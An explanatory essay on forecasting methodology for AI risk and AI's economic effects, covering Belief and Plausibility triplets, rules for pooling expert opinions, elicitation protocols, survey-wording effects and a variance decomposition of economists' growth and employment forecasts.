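Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the Belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6. At least two sides are blank, so at most four can have stars, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is the person's ignorance about the unseen sides. If asked for a probability, the person might extrapolate from the three sides they have seen and say 1/3.

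For this die, Belief and Plausibility are also the lower and upper probabilities, because the rate at which it lands on a star must be between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn warns that this can fail when an analyst combines conflicting evidence from several sources. Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, worked through such a case and concluded that the theory's results should not, in general, be read as probabilities.

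Evidence about AI catastrophe is often more like testimony than a half-seen die. Lohn imagines a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Belief in Mustard's guilt is 80%, but Belief in his innocence is zero, because an unreliable witness may still be right. The Plausibility of his guilt is therefore 100%.

Lohn writes an expert's opinion as a triplet of numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The triplet for a star on the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third.

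An expert who says only "20%" has not given enough information for a triplet. She may mean that she has some evidence for catastrophe and otherwise doesn't know, which is [0.2, 0, 0.8], or that the remaining 80% is evidence against it, which is [0.2, 0.8, 0]. In the second case, an analyst who considers her only 30% reliable could multiply the 0.2 and the 0.8 by 0.3 and count the rest as ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

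### Combining two experts

Suppose a second witness, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum of the same murder. If only one person did it, the witnesses can't both be reliable. Multiplying their reliabilities gives four cases:

- Only the first witness is reliable, so Mustard is guilty: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20.
- Only the second is reliable, so Plum is guilty: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.
- Neither is reliable: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.
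- Both are reliable, which is impossible: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

Dempster's rule discards the impossible case and divides the weights of the other three by their total, 0.40, so the Belief in Mustard's guilt is 0.50. Yager's rule instead counts the impossible case's weight as ignorance, so the Belief stays at 0.20.

Lohn applies both rules to two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of an AI catastrophe. He first treats the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against catastrophe. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32. Dempster's rule divides 0.03 and 0.68 by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. With no ignorance left, Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042.

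If the remainders are ignorance, the experts do not conflict. Each has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so the combined Belief rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the Plausibility is 1. In Lohn's third case, the analyst treats the remainders as evidence against catastrophe but considers both experts only 30% reliable.

| Meaning of the remainder | Belief (Dempster) | Plausibility (Dempster) | Belief (Yager) | Plausibility (Yager) |
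|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against catastrophe | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The combined Belief varies about tenfold, depending mostly on what the experts meant by the part they left unstated, which supports Lohn's advice to ask them what they meant. The two rules give very different results when the experts conflict sharply, but similar results when both are mostly ignorant.

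### When to multiply and when to average

When neither expert admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same result as multiplying their odds. For example, multiplying odds of 3 to 17 (15%) by odds of 1 to 4 (20%) gives 3 to 68 (4.2%). According to Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) in *Every pooling rule has its world*, this is correct under three conditions: both experts are calibrated, their evidence is independent given the outcome, and both started from a probability of 50%.

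The combined probability depends on what the experts believed before they saw the evidence. An expert who started from 50% and now says 15% has found evidence against catastrophe, and two such experts together should be more confident than either alone that it won't happen. But if both started from 10%, each has found evidence for catastrophe. Tammet and his coauthors give a correction that counts the shared starting point only once. The corrected probability is 28% if both experts started from 10%, and 81% if both started from 1%. Lohn's 0.042 is right only for experts who thought a catastrophe as likely as not before they looked at the evidence.

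Experts on AI risk also read many of the same papers. If two experts have the same evidence and interpret it differently, multiplying their odds counts that evidence twice. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for such cases. For a yes-or-no question with equal weights, this means taking the geometric mean of the odds, as Bates did. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the result is the probability a hypothetical expert would reach if the strength of her evidence were the average of everyone's.

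For the experts at 15% and 20%, logarithmic pooling gives 17.4% and a simple average gives 17.5%. The two methods differ far more when the opinions are further apart. For probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, logarithmic pooling gives about 1.8% and the average is about 12.6%. Logarithmic pooling also works on triplets. For the two experts whom the analyst considers 30% reliable, Lohn gets [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], where the Belief lies between the two experts' Beliefs instead of above both.

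Lohn favors logarithmic pooling partly because it is "externally Bayesian", which he describes as meaning that the order of combining experts does not matter. He says that averaging lacks this property, but it has the property as he describes it. Averaging A with B, then averaging the result with C, gives the same answer as averaging A with C and B with C, then averaging those two results.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) uses the usual definition, which calls a pooling method externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether each expert updates on new evidence before pooling or the analyst updates the pooled probability afterward. Suppose the groups that put the probability of catastrophe at 0.001 and 0.25 both see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Updating each group and then averaging gives 39%, while averaging first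 and then updating gives 59%. Logarithmic pooling gives 15% either way. The property applies only to evidence that all the experts receive. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes that it does not cover experts who hold different data.

Logarithmic pooling fails another reasonable test, that adding outcomes together before or after pooling should give the same answer. Suppose one expert gives 1% to a catastrophe from misuse of AI and 20% to one from loss of control, and another expert reverses the numbers. Both put the total at 21%. Pooling their totals gives 21%, but pooling the separate outcomes and then adding the two kinds of catastrophe gives about 10%. Averaging gives 21% both ways. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can pass both tests. It also reports a reply from several statisticians, who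 doubt that the tests matter, since a pooled distribution is nobody's actual opinion and need not behave like one.

Tammet and his coauthors show that averaging is correct when exactly one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. A forecaster with several rival models is in this situation if one of the models is right. Anyone who publishes a combined forecast should therefore explain how its sources are related, because the same two numbers can lead to very different answers depending on that relationship.

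### Could groups 250 times apart share the same Belief?

Lohn uses triplets to argue that the groups who put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 0.001 and 0.25 could, at least mathematically, have had the same Belief in it. Each triplet lists the certainty of catastrophe, the certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The skeptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group might hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. To turn a triplet into a probability, he disregards ignorance and divides the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties. This gives 0.001 for the skeptics and 0.25 for the concerned group, although both have a Belief of 0.0005. The groups would then disagree only about the certainty of no catastrophe and about how much they don't know.

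There are other ways to convert triplets. Cuzzolin reviews several, and three of them give quite different results for Lohn's two groups.

| Conversion | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard ignorance | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Split ignorance equally | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Plausibility of catastrophe, divided by the sum of both Plausibilities | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Either alternative shrinks the 250-fold gap to a factor of two or less and gives the skeptics a figure of 25% or more, which no skeptic would accept.

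Disregarding ignorance gives a probability of 1 to catastrophe even when an expert has only a tiny amount of evidence for it and none against it, as in [0.001, 0, 0.999], which is a serious drawback. The experts at 15% and 20% also get a probability of 1 when the rest of their assessment is ignorance.

Splitting ignorance equally avoids this. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) gives Philippe Smets's argument that someone with no grounds to favor one outcome over another should treat them as equally likely. But the resulting probability depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. If the skeptics list two kinds of catastrophe and one of safety, catastrophe gets two-thirds of the ignorance instead of half, and its probability rises from 25% to 33%.

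The third conversion gives the same result as starting from 50% and combining that with the triplet by Dempster's rule. Lohn writes in a footnote that ignorance is effectively a starting probability of 0.5, which describes this conversion better than the one he uses. A person can also start from another number, such as 1%. The skeptics' triplet then lowers the probability to about 0.5%, and the concerned group's triplet leaves it at about 1%. Treated as evidence, the two triplets differ by only a factor of two in the odds, and only the first conversion turns that into a factor of 250.

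Lohn's more general point still holds. Even if ignorance is split equally, the skeptics could hold [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499]. These triplets give probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25, although both groups' Belief is 0.0005. But the skeptics in this example are almost completely sure that there will be no catastrophe, whereas Lohn's are half ignorant. We can't tell from the published probabilities which description is right, and Lohn suspects from the groups' stated reasons that their Beliefs did differ.

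### Zadeh's two doctors

*Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for evidence theory, works through the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule, devised by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and assigns 1% to a brain tumor. Another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion and also assigns 1% to a tumor. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumor certain. It is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so the rule discards 0.9999 of the combined weight as conflict and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, which gives 1.

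Dempster's rule could produce the same absurdity when combining two AI forecasts. One forecaster might be 99% sure that AI progress will stall and another 99% sure that it will be fast and harmless, with each giving the other 1% to catastrophe. Dempster's rule would then give catastrophe a Belief of 1, meaning certainty. Yager's rule would give it a Belief of 0.0001 and treat the remaining 0.9999 as ignorance.

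Part of the fault lies in the inputs, because each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would also leave only the tumor. If each doctor moved 0.1 percentage points from their own diagnosis to the other's, Dempster's rule would give the tumor about 5%. An analyst who uses the rule therefore has to be very careful about assigning zeros.

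The software guide defends evidence theory by setting up the problem differently, and its results match those of the "disjunctive" rule, which assumes only that at least one doctor is right. That rule gives the tumor a Belief of 0.0001 and a Plausibility of 0.02. Dezert, Tchamova and Han took the opposite side. They built an electronic circuit that physically combines two sources like the doctors, and report that its output contradicts Dempster's rule.

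A circuit can show that Dempster's rule fails for sources related in the way the circuit's builders chose. Tammet and his coauthors describe a process for which the rule is exactly right. Each source either has decisive evidence or has none, and two opposing sources can never both have it. This is why the rule suits the two witnesses. Two experts who disagree about AI risk may both have good evidence, and then there is no impossible case to discard.

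### Pearl's objections

*Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) argues that Belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which is different from the probability that the claim is true. This problem would remain with any rule for combining evidence. Someone deciding whether to replace a part in a faulty circuit wants to know how likely the part is to be broken, even if nobody can prove it. Similarly, a government deciding whether to prepare for an AI catastrophe needs to know how likely one is, and a Belief near zero may only mean that proof is scarce.

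Pearl illustrates the difference with an example. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter correctly guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin, so Paul's probability of winning is 50%. But his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Paul learned the filling, his Belief would rise to 50%, whether it was ham or turkey. He knows this in advance, yet his Belief stays at zero until he learns which it is. A person who made decisions by Belief could therefore pay for useless information.

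The gap between Belief and Plausibility can also be narrow when much ignorance remains. In a puzzle that Pearl discusses, one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. A jailer who knows which one is guilty tells the first prisoner that the second is innocent. If the first is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that the first prisoner is guilty could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule nevertheless makes both Belief and Plausibility exactly 1/2, as if the probability were known precisely.

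Belief functions, the mathematical form of evidence theory, also have trouble with conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that AI will raise productivity if computing stays cheap and 70% sure if it doesn't, and has no opinion about the price of computing. She should be at least 70% sure that productivity will rise, but Pearl shows that the usual way of encoding two such rules gives a Belief of only 63%. This is a handicap for AI forecasting because many forecasts, including Carlsmith's, consist of probabilities that depend on earlier steps. Walley's sets of probabilities can handle such cases, and Walley (1999) argues in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* that they are considerably more general than belief functions.

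Lohn quotes Pearl's praise that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in his next sentence, Pearl writes that the methods for turning this evidence into an overall opinion can't make use of that richness, and that simpler methods compete with them.

But the praise was sincere. Pearl observes that someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" usually wants the listener to become more confident. The 20% describes how much support the speaker's evidence adds. Pearl translates it into ordinary probability by multiplying the listener's odds by 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. Lohn's two experts with no evidence against catastrophe would multiply the odds by 1.18 and 1.25, or about 1.47 together. Policymakers who started from 1% would therefore move to about 1.5%. If they instead mistook the experts' combined Belief of 0.32 for a probability, they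 would overstate the risk about twentyfold.

### A distribution over probabilities

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with ordinary probabilities, can reply that none of this machinery is needed. A distribution over possible biases expressed ignorance about the trick coin, and the same approach works for Lohn's die. Suppose a person initially thought every possible share of starred sides was equally likely. After seeing one star and two blanks, she gives a 29% probability to the die having one starred side, 34% to two, 26% to three and 11% to four. Her probability that the next roll is a star is about 37%. Her distribution runs from 1/6 to 4/6, the same values as Belief and Plausibility, and also shows how likely each possible share is.

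The additional information comes from an additional assumption. Someone who thought makers of such dice rarely use more than one star would give different percentages, but Belief and Plausibility would stay at 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure that forecasters can rarely justify, such as treating all values in a range as equally likely. The die has a definite number of stars, but for human extinction it is less clear what a distribution over probabilities describes, unless the forecaster links each probability to a particular model or cause.

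A more technical objection comes from a theorem by Balch and colleagues. According to *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025), the theorem shows that, without real prior information, any method of turning data into a probability distribution will give high probability to some false claims almost every time. Suppose AI makes programmers exactly twice as fast, but an experiment measures the speed-up so imprecisely that the resulting distribution spreads from 0.5 to 10. That distribution will give a very high probability to the false claim that the speed-up is outside the range from 1.9 to 2.1. A less precise experiment would make that probability even higher.

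A Bayesian can answer that someone who knows very little should doubt any narrow range. Martin also concedes that complete ignorance is rare. Past statistics offer some guidance on AI's economic effects, so a probability distribution is usually defensible there, as long as forecasters check how much the answer changes under other reasonable starting assumptions. The case for ranges is stronger for extinction, where the answer depends almost entirely on those assumptions. How to act on a range and how to update it on evidence are separate problems.

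### No record of accuracy

Lohn knew of no earlier work that applied Belief and Plausibility to AI risk, so nobody can check whether experts who report them forecast well. Finding out would require enough catastrophes to compare with the forecasts, and he hopes there will never be that many. He thinks Belief and Plausibility could be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with those. They could also be more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true.

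Ordinary probabilities have at least been tested on other questions. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites studies in which logarithmic pooling did very well on real forecasts. To compare rules for combining probabilities, Tammet and his coauthors simulated a bettor who relied on the combined probability. When the evidence was independent, averaging the forecasts left the bettor after ten rounds with about 54% of the money that the correct rule would have earned. Multiplying the odds when averaging was correct cost the bettor nearly as much. Both rules put the combined probability above 50% in the same cases, so a test that only counts correct yes-or-no answers would score them equally.

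Even with plenty of outcomes, ranges would be hard to score. A good scoring rule for probabilities gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really think. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, explain why this fails for a forecaster who thinks the probability of rain is somewhere between 50% and 70%. One report may have the better expected score if the probability is 50%, and another if it is 70%, so she has no single best report. Several earlier papers had proved that no scoring rule of the usual kind can solve this problem.

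Singh and his coauthors found a way around the problem. The person who will use the forecast tells the forecaster in advance which methods she might use to settle the ambiguity, such as taking an average or assuming the worst, and how likely she is to use each. Scoring the forecast with a method picked at random from these then rewards an honest range. Researchers could use such a score to start building a record on AI questions that resolve within months, such as the next measurement of how much AI speeds up programmers.

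Lohn says he wants to move away from single probabilities mainly to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to improve accuracy. His brief reports no experiment testing whether triplets do this, but one could be run without waiting for a catastrophe, by giving some policymakers a probability and others a triplet and comparing what they understood.

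## Asking experts and separating the sources of their uncertainty

Researchers have to collect experts' opinions before combining them, and the way they ask affects the answers. This step, called elicitation, can also show where a group's uncertainty comes from. If a hundred economists' forecasts together cover a wide range, the economists may all be unsure, or each may be fairly sure of something different.

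### From a judgment to a distribution

For a quantity such as economic growth, researchers usually ask for several percentiles. An economist might give 1%, 2.5% and 4% as her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

Three percentiles don't fully determine a distribution, so researchers fit a curve to them. With a normal distribution, the bell curve, this economist's probability of growth above 5% is 1.6%. A Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, fits the same three answers but gives 3.6%. She expressed no view about which curve is right, so a small probability read from a fitted curve partly reflects the researcher's choice of curve.

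Researchers can also ask for conditional forecasts, such as how fast the economy will grow if AI progress is rapid. These help to show whether two people who disagree about growth disagree about AI or about the economy. Researchers can also use them to check a person's answers against each other. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% probability, and expects 5% growth in that case and 2% otherwise, should expect 2.6% overall. If she says 4%, at least one answer is wrong, and the researcher can ask her to reconsider. Her written reasons can also reveal that she has misread the question.

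The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a protocol that weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the researcher knows but the experts don't. Suppose each expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for 20 such questions. For a well-calibrated expert, about one true answer should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th. An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern at least as much by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores 0.83, while an overconfident expert with five answers in each of the four ranges scores 0.00014. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, but the second score varies much less, so the overconfident expert gets almost no weight.

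Other protocols rely on discussion. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer alone, discuss each other's answers, and then answer again in private. The researcher averages the second answers. In SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), a facilitator helps the experts agree on a single distribution, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would think after hearing the discussion.

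Discussion helps when experts have understood a question differently or know different facts, but the distribution they agree on does not show how much they disagreed beforehand. Cooke's method has a different problem with long-term AI forecasts, because nobody knows whether experts who do well on test questions about the present also do well on questions about 2050. The large surveys of AI's effects use none of these protocols in full. They question many people separately, though some apply a rough version of Cooke's idea by including superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate.

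### How wording moves the answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

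The date respondents gave for machines being able to do every occupation is 69 years later than the date they gave for every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large, since occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about one job that is hard to automate may have made the whole process seem slower.

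Respondents may also have misread the question. Its instructions were "Think feasibility, not adoption," but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Busy researchers filling in a survey could have made the same mistake.

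The format of the question also affects experts' forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would happen by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers, so it depends partly on the decision to give each format to half of the respondents.

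The effects were smaller for this survey's questions about catastrophe. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, which is one of the ways AI could cause it. The narrower outcome cannot be more probable, yet 51% of respondents gave it a probability above 10%, compared with 47% for the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. But if respondents had thought the other ways were important, their answers to the broader question should have been clearly higher.

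A much larger effect appeared in a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, an online essay from November 2025, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. A researcher who works on the institute's surveys replied that this is a problem of measuring very small probabilities, as distinct from an effect of phrasing. Either way, most respondents probably had no settled probability in mind.

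The *Scientific American* article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes a more basic objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He argued that asking AI researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. Comparing the versions above can't test this, because all of them mention extinction. Grace's survey also asked everyone to divide 100% among five possible long-run impacts of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad, and mentioned extinction only as an example of an extremely bad impact. The median for that outcome was also 5%, but people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may well put something on each.

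Better wording would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people who have the same training and employer and study the same evidence often disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

### Growth and jobs under three scenarios

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what forecasters of the American economy disagree about. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest at policy organizations. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those invited, but this cannot correct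 for any difference in opinion between those who accepted and those with similar backgrounds who declined.

Respondents gave a probability to each of three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
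- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely people use it. On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. They then forecast the economy both overall and assuming each scenario came true. The table shows the median forecasts for annual GDP growth, averaged over the five years up to each date, and for the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

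| Group | Growth to 2030: overall | If rapid | Growth to 2050: overall | If rapid | Participation in 2050: overall | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists expected considerable progress in AI but growth close to the recent average of 2.4%, because they thought rapid progress was unlikely and would raise growth by only 1.3 percentage points compared with slow progress. Their median forecasts for growth to 2030 were 2.0% if progress is slow, 2.6% if moderate and 3.3% if rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or about 2.5%. In their written reasons, they most often cited the decades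 that electricity, cars and computers took to raise productivity, but also an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Still, 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts with which Karger and colleagues compare it.

Participation was about 62% in early 2026. The economists expected it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 if AI progress is slow and to 55.0% if it is rapid. Among 270 million adults, that difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which the paper rounds to 10 million lost jobs. The researchers warn that the difference does not isolate AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

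Even if progress is rapid, no group expected growth near the 30% or so a year that some researchers have discussed. The economists' forecast of 3.5% is below the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. But the economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario. When Karger and colleagues pooled their distributions for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the 10th percentile was just under 45% and the 90th was almost 65%. At the low end, tens of millions of people would have left the labor force.

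### Splitting the variance

The spread of a pooled distribution includes both each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people. A variance decomposition separates the two. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and it can be divided into parts that add up to the total.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters who predict growth to 2030. The figures after ± are standard deviations, the square roots of the variances.

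| Forecaster | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

Their average probability of rapid progress is 25%. In the pooled forecast for that scenario, A counts four times as much as B, having given it four times the probability, so mean growth is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. In the other scenario, A has 40% of the weight and B has 60%, which gives 2.24%. The variance then has three parts:

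- **Between the scenarios:** 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39.
- **Each forecaster's own uncertainty within a scenario:** 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
- **Disagreement within a scenario:** A and B differ by 2 points if progress is rapid and by 0.4 otherwise. With their weights, this comes to 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19.

The total is 6.05, and 89% of it lies between the scenarios. Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur accounts for 78% of the total, and their disagreement about the probability of rapid progress accounts for the other 11%. This last part equals the squared gap between the scenarios' mean growth rates, 5.36², times the variance of the two probabilities, 0.15².

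The real economists' answers gave almost the opposite result.

| Source of variance in growth to 2030 | Invented pair | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' own uncertainty within scenarios | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Individuals' own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 11% | 0.3% |

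The pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points, so the share from disagreement about growth within the scenarios corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and the share from disagreement about AI progress to only 0.08. The second figure is small because the economists' probabilities of rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and rapid progress changes expected growth by only about one point. If it changed growth by 5.4 points, as in the invented example, the same disagreement about AI would produce about thirty times as much variance. The 0.3% share therefore depends on the economists' shared view that even rapid progress would have a modest effect on growth.

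The largest share, 78.7%, is individuals' own uncertainty, and it doesn't separate ignorance about AI's effects from chance, such as whether a recession falls within the five years. Much of this uncertainty has little to do with rapid AI progress, since growth would be hard to forecast even without AI. Leaving out the rapid scenario reduces the standard deviation by only 9%, from 1.49 to 1.36.

Disagreement accounts for more of the variance in the economists' forecasts over longer periods. For labor force participation, disagreement within scenarios rises from 11.6% of the variance for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050. Disagreement about which scenario will occur stays at 0.2%.

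### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He argued that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI's capabilities will improve, and much less over its current impact, the speed of adoption, or how easily AI can replace people. On this view, Acemoglu expects almost no growth from AI and other economists describe explosive growth because they apply similar economic mechanisms to very different kinds of AI.

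Karger and colleagues found that disagreement within scenarios was much larger than disagreement about AI progress for every group and outcome they analyzed. A February 2026 survey of a separate panel supports this finding. The panel thought rapid progress more likely, with a median probability of 20% among its economists, compared with 10% in the main survey. But its economic forecasts were little different, and the economists' median forecast for growth to 2030 was again 2.5%.

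The decomposition has several weaknesses, some of which the paper discusses. Each scenario covers many abilities, from research to housework, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine different AI. One may imagine superb software and clumsy robots, while the other imagines both at their best. The method would then count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. A similar problem arises if one person imagines progress that barely qualifies as rapid and another imagines far more. Karger and his coauthors think the effect is limited. Participants' written reasons suggest that those who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, toward faster software progress and slower robotics progress.

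The decomposition also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave 10th and 90th percentiles only for rapid progress and overall. Economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress. A quarter of them put it at 16.8% or below, and a quarter at 60% or above. But their median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 percentage points apart, and a rough calculation suggests that counting this disagreement separately would move only one or two percent of the variance.

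Some economists gave incoherent answers. Suppose an economist's overall forecast has a standard deviation of 1 point, but she gives rapid progress a 30% probability and a standard deviation of 2 points. The rapid scenario alone contributes at least 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the total variance, but her overall forecast has a variance of only 1, so no forecast for the other scenarios could make her answers consistent. Karger and colleagues found that 11–21% of economists' answers failed in this way, depending on the question, and excluded them. People who give rapid progress a high probability can more easily fail this test, so the exclusions may have removed some of the people whose views about AI differ most from the rest. Fitting the wrong curve to someone's percentiles can also make sensible answers look incoherent.

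The survey showed past data prominently beside each question, which the researchers suggest may have drawn forecasts too close to history. They also capped growth at 10% when pooling the distributions, so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate. Both choices make it harder to see the views of people who expect AI to transform the economy.

Those people are central to Cunningham's argument, and the survey may include too few of them to test it. Karger's result is strong evidence about disagreement among academic economists, but Cunningham could still be right about the gap between those economists and the leaders of AI companies. However, economists who suppose that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 still forecast growth of only 3.3%. Unless they failed to take the scenario literally, or the companies' leaders have even more capable AI in mind, a large part of that gap must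 also come from disagreement about economics.

### A panel that answers every month

The second panel was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The first three surveys included 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer five or six questions roughly every month and explain their reasons. For quantities, they usually give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The institute plans to continue the panel for at least three years. Unlike Karger's survey, which paid people for their time and for good explanations, LEAP also awards prizes for accuracy.

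Across all the LEAP questions that asked for percentiles, individuals' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance in experts' forecasts and disagreement between experts for 51%. One question asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%. The middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, about as wide as the range between a typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles, which were 9% and 28%.

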